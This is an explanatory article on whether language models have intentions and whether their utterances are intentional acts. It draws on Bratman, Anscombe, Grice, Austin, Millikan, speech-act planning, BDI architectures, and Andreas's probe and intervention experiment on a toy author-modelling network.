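# Do language models have intentions, and are their utterances intentional actions?

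## Intention, practical reasoning and how a language model produces text

An intention is a state that commits its holder to a course of action and guides that action. People constantly use intentions to explain what others do and say. For example, a host mentions that the kettle is on because she means to offer tea. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Chatbots built on such networks hold fluent conversations, and researchers disagree about how far ordinary mental terms apply to them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe views ranging from flat denial that the models have beliefs and desires to full acceptance that they do.

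Suppose a traveller asks a language model assistant for help planning a Sunday, and the model produces the sentence "I'll look for an evening flight so that you can keep your lunch." From a human travel agent, the sentence would report an intention to search for flights. Saying it would also be an intentional act, done perhaps to reassure the client. An agent with no plan to search could still say the same words deliberately, to get the client off the phone. We can therefore ask whether anything about the model amounts to an intention to look for a flight, and separately whether producing the sentence was an act done with an aim, such as getting the reader to believe something. Philosophers call an aim of this kind a communicative intention.

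### Intention and its neighbours

Intention is easy to confuse with intentionality, the property of being about something, partly because the adjective "intentional" is used for both. A map of Lisbon and the belief that Lisbon is hilly are both about Lisbon, but neither is a commitment to do anything. The sentence about the evening flight is about a flight regardless of who or what produced it, so its being about something cannot show that anyone intended anything.

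An intention is not a conscious experience. A woman who plans to fly home on Sunday still intends to do so while she sleeps on Friday night. Some philosophers hold that acting for a reason involves knowing what one is doing, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), this knowledge need not involve conscious belief.

A person can have conflicting desires without being irrational. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) gives the example of wanting to play basketball today and also wanting to finish a paper today, while knowing there isn't time for both. Someone who knew this and still intended to do both would be irrational. People also distinguish desires from intentions in everyday life. Malle and Knobe (2001) describe a woman who wonders whether a man merely wishes to propose to her or has decided to.

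The same words can express a prediction or an intention. "I am going to fail this exam" is a prediction if the speaker backs it up with evidence, such as not having opened the book. It expresses an intention if she backs it up with a reason for wanting to fail. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguished the two by the justification a speaker would give, and thought introspection useless for the purpose. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* considers an apparent exception, the answer "Because I always do what I want", which is evidence that the speaker will fail only if she already intends to. A person can also intend something without predicting it. In Bratman's example, he plans to stop at the bookstore on the way home, knowing that he may well forget once he is on his bike.

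### Bratman's planning theory

The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives a counterexample to the view that intending to do something is just wanting to do it and believing that one will. Ed wants to retaliate against someone and expects that he will, but he is still making up his mind, so he does not yet intend to.

Bratman developed a theory of what Ed lacks, most fully in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. He begins with intentions for the future and asks what purpose they serve. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, a later restatement of the theory, he gives two reasons for having them. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it before the moment of action. People also have to coordinate with others and with themselves at later times. An example adapted from one of his shows how intentions meet these needs.

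Maya is away for the weekend. She would like to have lunch with an old friend on Sunday, and she has to fly home the same day. Seats are left on a cheap flight at 2 p.m. and a more expensive one at 7 p.m. At first she only desires the lunch and the cheap flight, and she can go on wanting both for as long as she likes. Then she decides on the lunch and tells her friend she will be there at 1 p.m. From then on she treats the lunch as fixed when planning the rest of the day, and her friend can rely on it too. An intention can settle a question this way even when her reasons favor neither option, as when two restaurants are equally good and she simply picks one.

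Maya can now rule out the two o'clock flight without comparing it with the lunch again, because it clashes with something she already intends. Bratman calls this a filter of admissibility, in which existing intentions remove options before any weighing begins. The filter is based on a requirement of strong consistency. All of a person's plans must be able to succeed together in a world where her beliefs are true.

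So Maya books the seven o'clock flight, and this gives her a problem she did not have before, which is how to get to the airport. Her plan is partial, and she has to fill it in by the time it matters. Bratman's name for this demand is means-end coherence. In one common formulation, a person goes wrong if she

- intends an end,
- believes that she must intend a certain means to achieve it, and
- does not intend that means.

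She can fix this by adopting the means or giving up the end. For Maya, the hotel shuttle at half past one is inadmissible because she will be at lunch, but a cab and a bus are both admissible. She weighs ordinary desires and beliefs against each other, such as those about speed and cost, only when choosing between these two options, and she chooses the cab. When the time comes and she notices, she goes out and at least tries to get one.

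The remaining feature is resistance to reconsideration. Bratman distinguishes cases by how new information affects the plan. If the airline cancels the evening flight, Maya has to think again, since she cannot rationally intend what she believes she cannot do. If she hears that her friend is bringing old photographs, she has one more reason to go and nothing to reconsider. In intermediate cases, the new information is relevant to the choice but doesn't require her to reconsider it. Suppose she learns on her way to lunch that a museum she has long wanted to see will close for good that afternoon. Had she known on Friday, she might have chosen the museum. But reconsidering takes time, her friend is already on the tram, and the rest of her day is planned around the lunch. Bratman concludes that if the benefit of switching is smaller than the trouble of reconsidering, she can reasonably go to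 lunch even though she would reasonably have changed her mind had she stopped to think. People seldom make this comparison. They have habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering, which Bratman judges by how well they serve a person's rational desires in the long run.

This separates Bratman from Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an interim report on what looks desirable given present information. On Davidson's view, there is no general reason to act on the report once the information turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks the comparison obscures the pressure to keep intentions stable.

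He does not, however, treat an intention as an additional reason to act. If it were, deciding to do something foolish could help to justify doing it. Other reasons can also outweigh an extra reason, whereas the demand to find means to one's ends is strict. Critics reply with a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention sets out. If the benefits of stable planning count in favour of each planned act, then intentions create reasons after all. If they do not, people have good reason to cultivate a habit that is irrational case by case. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny go further and regard the special requirements on intention as a myth, holding that only the reasons for particular actions are real.

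Others defend the desire-and-belief view outright. Bratman had challenged its defenders to explain why intentions control conduct, have inertia and feed into further reasoning, and Sinhababu tries to do so in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. If Sinhababu is right, a language model would need only states that work together as a desire and a belief to have intentions, whereas on Bratman's view it would also need something that persists, excludes options and prompts a search for means.

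### Acting intentionally

Planning theory starts from intentions about the future, whereas Anscombe started from what people are doing now. In her best-known example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. Suppose both say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective's mistake is in his list, while the man's is in what he did, and it would be absurd for the man to correct it by changing the word on his list.

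Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains the modern term "direction of fit" through the same pair: the detective corrects a mismatch by changing the list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket. Philosophers now commonly apply the term to mental states. A belief should fit the world, while the world should come to fit a desire or an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, this thesis differs from Anscombe's own, though writers from John Searle in 1975 onwards have credited her with it. Her point was about whether a piece of paper serves as an order or as a record. Its words do not determine which, and the same is true of the words "I'll look for an evening flight".

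Anscombe also argued that an act is intentional only under a description. In her example, a man moving his arm up and down at a pump is also pumping water into a house, making a funny shadow on the rock behind him and, since there is poison in the water, poisoning the people who live there. These all describe a single action. To find out which descriptions it is intentional under, Anscombe would ask the man "Why are you doing that?", in the sense that calls for a reason. The action is intentional under a description if he answers "To fill the tank" or "For no particular reason", but not if he answers "I didn't know I was".

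His answers also have an order, since he moves his arm to pump and pumps to supply the house. Anscombe held that this order makes the action intentional, and that no extra inner event is needed alongside the movement. The test is harder to apply when the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care and was only doing his job. Anscombe did not count this reply among those that mark an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention counts the poisoning as intentional, although the man did not intend it.

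The same question arises for text. When the model produced its sentence to the traveller, it also produced thirteen words of English and an offer of help. If any of this was intentional, we still have to say under which description it was.

In a 1963 paper, *Actions, Reasons and Causes*, Davidson analysed acting with an intention as acting on a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude to actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A man who raises his arm to signal for a cab wants to signal and believes that raising his arm will do it. This desire and belief are the reason he acts, and not merely a reason he has, because they cause his arm to go up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action calls this causal theory the classic account. Davidson at first saw no need for a separate state of intending, but he had changed his mind by 1978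 because people can intend to do things they have taken no step towards. For example, a reviewer can intend to review a book she has not yet opened.

An intention can cause the intended movement in the wrong way, through what philosophers call a deviant causal chain. Suppose a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the movement he intended, yet he did not shake intentionally. Some causal theorists answer that an intention must guide the movement throughout, whereas this one only started it. Other philosophers, including Anscombe, think the problem has no solution. A similar problem arises in experiments on neural networks. Showing that an internal state makes a certain output more likely does not yet show that the state guided the output in the way an intention guides an act.

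Bratman adds a complication with an example in which he plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and he knows this. He hits target 1 by skill, in the way he was trying to, so it seems he hit it intentionally. But if he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, because he was trying just as hard to hit it. He would then have had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, which would be irrational, yet his strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that a person who does something intentionally must intend something, but not necessarily the thing he does.

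### From planning theory to software

The planning theory soon became a design for computer programs. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, sketched an architecture that stores an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately, along with a library of recipes for action. One process looks for means to the ends the agent has already adopted, and another proposes new options when the environment changes. A compatibility filter removes options that conflict with existing plans, unless an override mechanism marks an option as important enough to reconsider those plans. A deliberation process then turns the best remaining options into new intentions. Such designs are called belief-desire-intention, or BDI, architectures. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, described one for managing air traffic, then under test at Sydney airport, and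 distinguished degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments, a single-minded agent drops a commitment when its beliefs change, and an open-minded agent does so when either its beliefs or its desires change. Rao (1996) observed that in the systems people built, the three attitudes tended to be data structures, so a programmer could find out what such a system intended by inspecting them.

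### How a language model produces text

A language model's designers specify a network and a training procedure, not a list of intentions. The procedure sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token of the input into a list of numbers and revise that list layer by layer, drawing on the other tokens according to their relevance. This lets the network connect "it" with "the class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy." The numbers the network computes while processing a particular text are its activations.

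At the end of this computation stands a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

that is, the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. Pretraining consists of adjusting the weights so that these probabilities fit a very large body of existing text, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. For each token, the training procedure measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A confident wrong guess therefore costs a great deal, and the procedure nudges the weights to reduce the cost.

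To produce text, a program runs the network, picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Suppose the text so far ends in "I'll look for an evening", and the network gives "flight" a probability of 0.6, "train" 0.3 and "bus" 0.1. The program can draw from these probabilities directly. It can also sharpen or flatten them with a setting called temperature, T, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1. At ordinary settings, the same request may produce "an evening flight" on one run and "an evening train" on the next.

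Pretraining alone produces what engineers call a base model. Millière and Buckner describe it as highly capable but hardly useful, because it continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Typically, developers first train the network on examples of requests with suitable responses, which teach it the format and norms of conversation. Then they have people rank alternative responses and train the network to favour the kind people prefer, with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the usual standards. The most advanced models are further trained to produce a "reasoning trace", or chain of thought, before the answer, and this trace can contain sentences that look very much like plans.

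Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a trained model does nothing but predict tokens just because pretraining rewards good token prediction. They call this mistake the redescription fallacy. Post-training optimises the network for other things, and a training objective does not fully describe the resulting system. Their warning does not establish what else, if anything, a particular model does. To find out, they look to careful behavioural experiments and study of the network's internal workings.

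### Network, instance and character

The word "model" can refer to several things, each of which could be what has the intention. One is the trained network, a fixed set of weights that is the same for every user and doesn't change during ordinary conversation. Another is an instance, which is one run of that network on one conversation or task. Many instances can run at once, one discussing flights and another correcting a computer program, with no text in common. From one token to the next, an instance carries forward the text so far, usually with stored activations that the network has computed from that text.

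A character is the speaker or author that the text portrays. Post-training makes the helpful assistant the usual character, but if a user asks for a story in which a smuggler lies to a customs officer, the text portrays a smuggler with his own plans.

In "I'll look for an evening flight", the word "I" most naturally stands for the assistant character, but an instance produced the word using the network's weights. The character, the instance and the network last for different lengths of time, which matters if intentions have to persist from when a person forms them until the time to act. The network may stay in service for months, but nothing in its weights concerns this traveller's lunch. The instance's text includes the lunch for as long as the conversation continues. The assistant character also appears in other people's conversations, where it has made no offer about flights. If the traveller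 opens a new conversation on Sunday morning, a new instance begins, with no record of the lunch or the offer unless other software copies them into its text.

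## Speaking as acting on an intention

A human travel agent who tells a client "I'll look for an evening flight" is at once uttering an English sentence, making an offer and perhaps calming the client. The philosopher J. L. Austin sorted such acts into three kinds in *How To Do Things with Words*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) calls this division something like canonical.

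The locutionary act is uttering a sentence with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning, asking or promising. Philosophers now often call this a speech act. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as persuading or alarming someone. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "Shoot her!", using "her" to refer to a particular woman. In saying this, he urges his hearer to shoot her. If the hearer comes to agree, the man has also persuaded him.

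Someone can know what a sentence means and still not know which illocutionary act the speaker performed. "You'll be more punctual in the future", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Speakers can remove the doubt with a phrase such as "I warn you that". Austin noticed that no such phrase exists for perlocutionary acts, since nobody convinces anyone by saying "I convince you that". He also held that an illocutionary act succeeds only if the audience understands it in the right way, a condition he called uptake. A speaker has warned his audience even if they understand and ignore him, but not if they fail to hear him.

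Austin thought that convention always determines whether an utterance is a warning or just a remark. Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, agreed that convention plays this role for some speech acts. When the foreman of a jury says "guilty" at the proper moment, legal procedure makes this the act of giving a verdict. But a person can warn a skater by saying "The ice over there is very thin", and Strawson could find no convention involved except those that give the words their meaning. He explained the warning by the speaker's intention, using a definition from Paul Grice.

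### A definition of speaker meaning

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". If spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken and there is still room. It also makes sense to say that somebody meant something by the rings, but not by the spots. Grice asked what this second, "nonnatural" kind of meaning consists of, and reached his answer by correcting simpler ones.

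Meaning something by an act takes more than intending it to make somebody believe something. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder to mislead the detective intends to produce a belief, but he means nothing by the handkerchief, because his plan depends on the detective not noticing his intention. Grice therefore required that the person also intend the audience to recognise the intention. This is still not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to see that he intends this. He has openly let her know that John is dead, but he hasn't told her.

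Grice found the missing element by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If Mr X sees a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man, he will be suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will affect him in this way only if he thinks that whoever drew it was trying to inform him, and not just doodling. In Strawson's layout of the resulting definition, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends

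1. to produce a certain response in a hearer by means of the utterance,
2. the hearer to recognise that she intends this, and
3. this recognition to be at least part of the hearer's reason for responding as he does.

Suppose Ada, who lives beside a lake, calls to a skater, "The ice over there is very thin." She intends him to believe that the ice is thin, which satisfies the first clause. She also intends him to realise that she is trying to convince him, which satisfies the second. The skater can't judge the ice from where he is, so he believes her because someone who probably knows is evidently trying to inform him. Ada is counting on him to believe her for that reason, as the third clause requires. If she had instead silently thrown a stone through the ice in front of him, she would have shown him that it was thin but not told him, because the hole would have convinced him whatever he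 thought of her purpose.

Ada no doubt also wants the skater to turn back. Grice did not count a further aim like this as part of what a speaker means if achieving it depends only on the hearer first coming to believe something. But if she shouts "Come back!", turning back is itself the response she intends. Grice similarly contrasts a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way with one who stops it by waving.

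Strawson thought the three clauses could hold without any communication. In a case modelled on his, Ben wants Clara to believe that the roof leaks, so he puts out a bucket and wet towels while she secretly watches. He knows she is watching, but she doesn't know that he knows. Clara realises he is staging the evidence. She trusts that he wouldn't want her to believe the roof leaks unless it did, so she believes it. Ben intended her to recognise his aim and to form the belief for that reason, but he has not told her anything. Strawson added a fourth intention, that the hearer should recognise the second one, and allowed that even this might not be enough.

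Later writers tried to stop the list from growing. Stephen Neale proposed dropping the third clause and adding that the speaker must not intend to deceive the hearer about the first two intentions. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson also use two intentions. As *The Gricean mentalistic picture of communicative agency* explains, their speaker intends to make some fact evident to the hearer, and intends to make that intention evident too. The skater understands Ada as soon as he recognises what she is trying to make evident. He may still not believe her, since that depends on whether he thinks she is honest and knows about ice. This fits Austin's distinction between uptake and persuasion.

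### Speech acts as steps in a plan

If people speak to achieve something, they should be able to plan what to say the way they plan a journey. John Searle drew on Austin and Grice to list the conditions for performing particular speech acts. On his account, a speaker who makes a proper request wants the hearer to do something and believes the hearer can do it. It must not be obvious that the hearer would do it anyway, and the utterance must be an attempt to get the hearer to do it. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, argued that some of these conditions follow from planning in general and needn't be listed separately for each speech act.

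They borrowed the idea of an operator from programs that plan physical actions. An operator describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold before anyone can use it, and its effects, which hold afterwards. Their first operator for informing someone of a proposition P was, in plain words:

```
INFORM (speaker, hearer, P)
  Can-do precondition:  the speaker believes P
  Want precondition:    the speaker believes that she wants
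                        to perform this act of informing
  Effect:               the hearer believes that the speaker
                        believes P
```

The effect does not include the hearer believing P, because he may understand the speaker without believing her. Cohen and Perrault therefore added a second operator, CONVINCE. Its precondition is that the hearer believes that the speaker believes P, and its effect is that the hearer believes P too.

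A planner works backwards from a goal. Ada wants the skater to believe that the ice is thin. CONVINCE would achieve this, but first he has to believe that she thinks the ice is thin. INFORM would give him that belief, and its preconditions already hold, so she speaks. Similarly, a planner that wants John to leave the room works out that John must first want to leave, so it asks him to. If John already wants to leave, the planner has no need to ask, which accounts for Searle's condition about obviousness. A question is a request that the hearer inform the speaker of something. The planner asks Joe "Where is Mary?" because it believes that Joe knows, though it doesn't know what he will answer.

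Cohen and Perrault tested their operators by combining them, and some failed. Suppose a father wants a child to tell her mother that the key is in the closet. Under the original version of INFORM, he could plan this only if he believed the child already thought the key was there. Cohen and Perrault changed the first precondition from "the speaker believes P" to P itself, which the father can check against his own beliefs. The child then learns where the key is from the request itself.

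Cohen wrote a computer program that could construct most of the plans in the paper, but the model is simple in several ways. CONVINCE makes hearers believe whatever they think the speaker believes, and a liar can even come to believe his own lie because his hearer now believes it. The paper uses "want" for wishing, hoping, desiring and intending alike, so the term doesn't capture the commitment that Bratman thought distinguishes intentions. Cohen and Perrault set out the plans that would make an utterance appropriate, without claiming that people actually plan their sentences this way.

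Cohen and Perrault also postponed Grice's requirement that the speaker intend the hearer to recognise what the speaker is doing. This turned out to matter because "I want you to open the door" and "Please open the door" can have the same effect on the hearer's beliefs. Yet a speaker who said the first can later insist that he was only telling the hearer what he wanted, while one who said the second can hardly deny that he was trying to get the door opened. Cohen and Perrault thought that explaining this difference would require describing speech acts as plans that the hearer is meant to recognise.

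### Children and habitual talk

Small children talk to people long before they can follow complicated thoughts about other people's thoughts. In *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, Moore sets out the problem this poses for Grice's account. Suppose one forager points at the ground to tell another that there are edible tubers there. On an influential analysis by Sperber, the second forager has to understand that the first intends him to believe that she intends him to believe that there are tubers, which takes four levels of thought about thoughts. Moore cites an experiment by Liddle and Nettle in which ten- and eleven-year-olds did slightly better than chance with three levels and no better than chance with four. In another, by Perner and Wimmer, six-year-olds could reason about beliefs about beliefs but five-year-olds could not.

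A related objection is that speakers who aim to change beliefs need the concept of a belief, including the idea that beliefs can be false, and young children may lack this concept. The evidence that they lack it has weakened, since tests that don't rely on language suggest that infants have some grasp of false belief.

Moore answers that the layers can be spread over two simple acts. A forager who wants her companion's digging stick calls out until he looks at her, and then points at the ground by her feet. She intends the call to make him attend to her gesture, and the gesture to make him look at the ground. She doesn't have to think about her own intentions, but she has tried to get a response and has deliberately done so in the open. Moore argues that this is enough to satisfy the first two clauses of the definition, together with the absence of any intent to deceive. If he is right, three-year-olds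 can communicate in Grice's sense without being able to state or even follow Sperber's four-level thought. But the argument covers only simple messages, and Moore accepts that trying to deceive a hearer may well require the concept of belief.

Adults raise a different difficulty, because they often speak without thinking about their intentions. A man who says "Fine, thanks" to his neighbour every morning seldom considers what he wants the neighbour to believe. Grice anticipated this and denied "peopling all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought speakers rarely formulate their intentions explicitly. People still attribute intentions to them as they do for other actions, by looking at what such an act normally achieves and what would make sense in the circumstances. If a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, for example, people understand that he doesn't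 want a bicycle pump. Even a conscious plan doesn't settle what a speaker means by a word, because he may announce that he will use it in an unusual sense and then slip back into the usual one.

This reply makes Grice's theory more believable as an account of everyday talk, and it fits Anscombe's view that an intentional action needs no extra inner event. It also makes the theory harder to test. If a sentence that suits its context is normally enough to show an intention, we need another way to distinguish a speaker who has the intention from one who has only learned to produce suitable sentences.

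### Conventions, norms and undertaken commitments

The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses the forms of words to explain much of what Grice explained by speakers' intentions. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, Millikan (2021) defines a conventional act as one that people copy from earlier acts, directly or through training, and whose form is partly arbitrary. A different form would have served as well if it had been equally widespread. People can follow conventions without knowing it. For example, they learn how far apart to stand in conversation because the other person moves if they get it wrong. An act's history determines which convention it belongs to, so a raised hand is a vote if it derives from earlier votes and a request to speak if it derives from earlier requests.

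Copied forms can also have purposes of their own. According to *Conventions and belief-desire psychology*, Millikan holds that the function of an ordinary descriptive sentence is to cause the hearer to form a true belief, which benefits both speaker and hearer. The speaker usually, but not always, has the same purpose. Millikan points out that an order is still an order even if the speaker expects the hearer to fail and intends only to distract him. Strawson himself had mentioned officials who give out information and openly don't care whether anyone accepts it.

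Some intentionalists respond by weakening the required intention. The speaker need only intend the hearer to recognise that she is trying to give him reason to believe she has the usual intention. Millikan thinks this complicates the theory in order to save it. Her alternative easily explains the insincere order, because the words keep their function whatever the speaker wants. But she does not say that convention can supply a missing intention. A community may agree to treat certain acts as if they were done with particular intentions, but this agreement would not create the intentions.

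Her view has difficulty with hearers who understand a sentence but reject it. *Conventions and belief-desire psychology* argues that she undermines the distinction between understanding and believing by denying that hearers need to read the speaker's mind. The skater who thinks Ada is playing a trick on him still understands what she said. David Lewis gave convention a large role but kept the speaker's beliefs in his account. According to Keiser's *Language without information exchange* (2020), Lewis held that speakers follow a convention of truthfulness and hearers one of trust, because both have an interest in acquiring information.

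Other philosophers define assertion by its rules or by its consequences for the speaker. Timothy Williamson proposed that a single rule defines assertion: one must assert only what one knows. A liar breaks this rule but still asserts, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. The rule would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any assertion, and why it seems wrong to tell a friend flatly that his lottery ticket has lost, based only on the odds.

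Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to commit oneself to it. If the skater asks Ada why he should think the ice is thin, she owes him a reason. He may also pass on what she said and refer anyone who doubts it to her. This commitment is a public responsibility, unlike the commitment involved in an intention. Ada remains responsible for her claim even if she spoke carelessly and had no plan.

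Both accounts easily cover the indifferent official, who can break the rule and owe reasons like anyone else. It is harder to explain on either account why an actor who speaks the same words on stage owes no reasons for them. Grice's followers can say that the actor does not intend the audience to believe him. Williamson or Brandom could reply that everyone knows when they are in a theatre and that different rules apply there.

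### What a speaker would need

Under Grice's definition, Ada must have intentions about the skater's state of mind. She must also think there is some chance that his recognising these intentions will help produce the belief she wants him to have, but she doesn't have to put any of this into words. On Moore's less demanding version, she must pursue a goal and understand that she will achieve it only if he attends to her.

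A speaker who plans as Cohen and Perrault describe needs a goal, a record of what the hearer believes and wants, and a way to work back from the goal to a sentence. She does not need to keep the goal once it no longer seems worthwhile.

Millikan holds that a sentence must descend from earlier uses of the same form, which give it its function. The speaker may have a different purpose or not care about the sentence's effect at all.

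On Williamson's account, a speaker must be subject to the rule of assertion, which means that it must make sense to criticise her for asserting what she does not know. Brandom requires that others be able to hold a speaker to what she has said. She must be able to give reasons for it, or take it back when she has none.

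## A probabilistic model of text written by agents with intentions

Grice's definition and Cohen and Perrault's planner both start from a speaker who has beliefs and aims and chooses words to achieve those aims. A language model learns from the words alone. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that it can still learn something about the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people who wrote its training text, because these help to predict what an author will write next.

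Some of Andreas's examples came from a version of GPT-3, an early large language model. In one, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf together in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt called Pat a physicist, the model's continuation had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and the text then corrected this. The same model continued "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by explaining that she always made it for the narrator as a child. He regards this contradiction as a failure to model any author with consistent beliefs.

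### How authors produce a corpus

Andreas uses the belief-desire-intention framework to describe where training text comes from. He imagines three random draws:

1. an author, with beliefs B and desires D, from a population of authors
2. a communicative intention I that suits those beliefs and desires
3. an utterance U that expresses the intention.

For example, a hotel guest believes that the walls are thin and wants to help other travellers. She forms the intention to warn them and writes "Bring earplugs" in a review. The corpus keeps the review and loses everything that led to it. The frequencies of texts in the corpus therefore follow the marginal distribution over utterances, which adds up the probabilities of all the routes to the same words:

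P(U) = Σ P(B, D) × P(I | B, D) × P(U | I), summed over all B, D and I

Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of this distribution. The smoothing gives some probability to texts that nobody has written yet.

The variable I is simpler than an intention in Bratman's or Grice's sense. For Andreas, a communicative intention represents information to pass on to others so that they will act in ways that serve the author's desires. His formulas don't require the reader to recognise the intention. They also don't model an intention's resistance to reconsideration, since the author draws one intention and can't change it. The mathematics works for any hidden cause of a text, intention or not.

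### What an ideal predictor does

The error that pretraining reduces is lowest, on average, when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Let x be the text so far and t a possible next token. By the definition of conditional probability, an ideal predictor gives t the probability

P(t | x) = P(x, t) / P(x)

In Andreas's model, every text has some intention behind it, so the numerator can be split up by intention:

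P(x, t) = Σ P(I) × P(x | I) × P(t | x, I), summed over all I

Here P(I) is how common the intention is among authors. Bayes's rule gives the probability of an intention once we have seen the text so far:

P(I | x) = P(I) × P(x | I) / P(x)

Putting these together, we get

P(t | x) = Σ P(I | x) × P(t | x, I), summed over all I

An ideal prediction is an average of the predictions for each possible intention, weighted by how probable that intention is given the text so far. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the same formula for hidden variables in general, such as the style of a text.

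Suppose a review begins "The owner practises the trumpet at dawn, so". Given these words, there is a 0.9 probability that the author intends to warn people and a 0.1 probability that she intends to amuse them. If "avoid" comes next with probability 0.4 in a warning and 0.1 in a joke, the ideal predictor gives it a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37.

When different intentions lead to the same words, a reader can't tell from the text which one the writer had. Suppose one guest writes a bad review of a hotel because he was disappointed, and another loves the hotel but writes a bad review to keep it quiet for his next visit. If the second guest writes exactly what a disappointed guest would, the review is no evidence for one intention over the other, and distinguishing them wouldn't improve a network's predictions.

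The formula also leaves open how a network arrives at its probabilities. An impossibly large table of texts and the tokens that follow them would give the same numbers without recording anything about authors. Andreas therefore makes two further claims, which experiments can test:

- C1: While predicting the next word, current models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author, or of other agents in the text.
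- C2: These representations then cause the model's predictions, so they are related to the generated text as an agent's state of mind is related to what the agent says.

He adds that this doesn't make the models generally like humans. In some contexts they have beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's motion planner does.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas illustrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles with no author labels and trained a small recurrent network to predict them. A recurrent network reads one token at a time, updating a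 list of numbers called its hidden state.

We can work out how much an ideal reader could learn about an author. Assume that the two sets have equal size and no propositions in common, and that authors draw each proposition independently. An A-type author then writes five A-propositions in a row with probability 1, a B-type author with probability 0, and an O-type author with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. Because the types are equally common, Bayes's rule gives

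P(A-type | five A-propositions) = 1 / (1 + 0 + 1/32) = 32/33

The sixth proposition will also be an A-proposition with probability 32/33 × 1 + 1/33 × 1/2 = 65/66. This is the weighted average from the derivation, with author types in place of intentions.

Even an ideal reader will sometimes misjudge the author. The best policy is to guess A-type after five A-propositions, B-type after five B-propositions, and O-type after any mixture. This policy fails only when an O-type author draws the first five propositions from one set. An O-type author does this with probability 2 × 1/32 = 1/16. One article in three has an O-type author, so the error rate is 1/3 × 1/16 = 1/48, and the best possible accuracy is 47/48, or 97.9%.

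Andreas trained a linear probe to predict the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token, and it was right for 98% of new articles. If each token stands for one proposition, the hidden state contained nearly all the information the text gave about the author. But this does not show that the network represented authors. An ideal reader only needs to know whether the article so far contains A-propositions, B-propositions or both, and the probe would do equally well if the network recorded only that.

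To test C2, Andreas set the network's initial hidden state to the average state from A-type articles. The network then produced A-type propositions 89% of the time, compared with 50% for an author picked at random. The remaining samples were O-type. The state that the probe could read therefore also influenced the output.

Andreas then asked whether the network as a whole is an agent with communicative intent, and answered "Clearly not". When he sampled articles from it freely, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. Taken together, the articles don't express any one coherent set of beliefs about the toy world, so the network isn't an A-type author even though it can produce an A-type author's text when it is in the right state.

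This argument is about the trained network. An instance that has produced five A-propositions will probably stay consistent to the end of its article. Some philosophers would attribute the resulting beliefs and intentions to a character the instance portrays.

Human authors have beliefs before they start writing. When an ideal predictor writes an article from scratch, each of the three author types starts with a probability of 1/3. If the predictor happens to draw an A-proposition first, the probability of an A-type author rises to 2/3, then to 4/5 after a second A-proposition and 8/9 after a third. A B-proposition after any of these would make the author O-type for certain. The author's type thus emerges from a series of random draws. Andreas argues that the effect on later text is the same as if the author had held the beliefs from the start, because the words already written limit what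 a consistent author could add. If a model happens to write that rutabagas are sentient, it then has to continue as somebody with this rare belief would.

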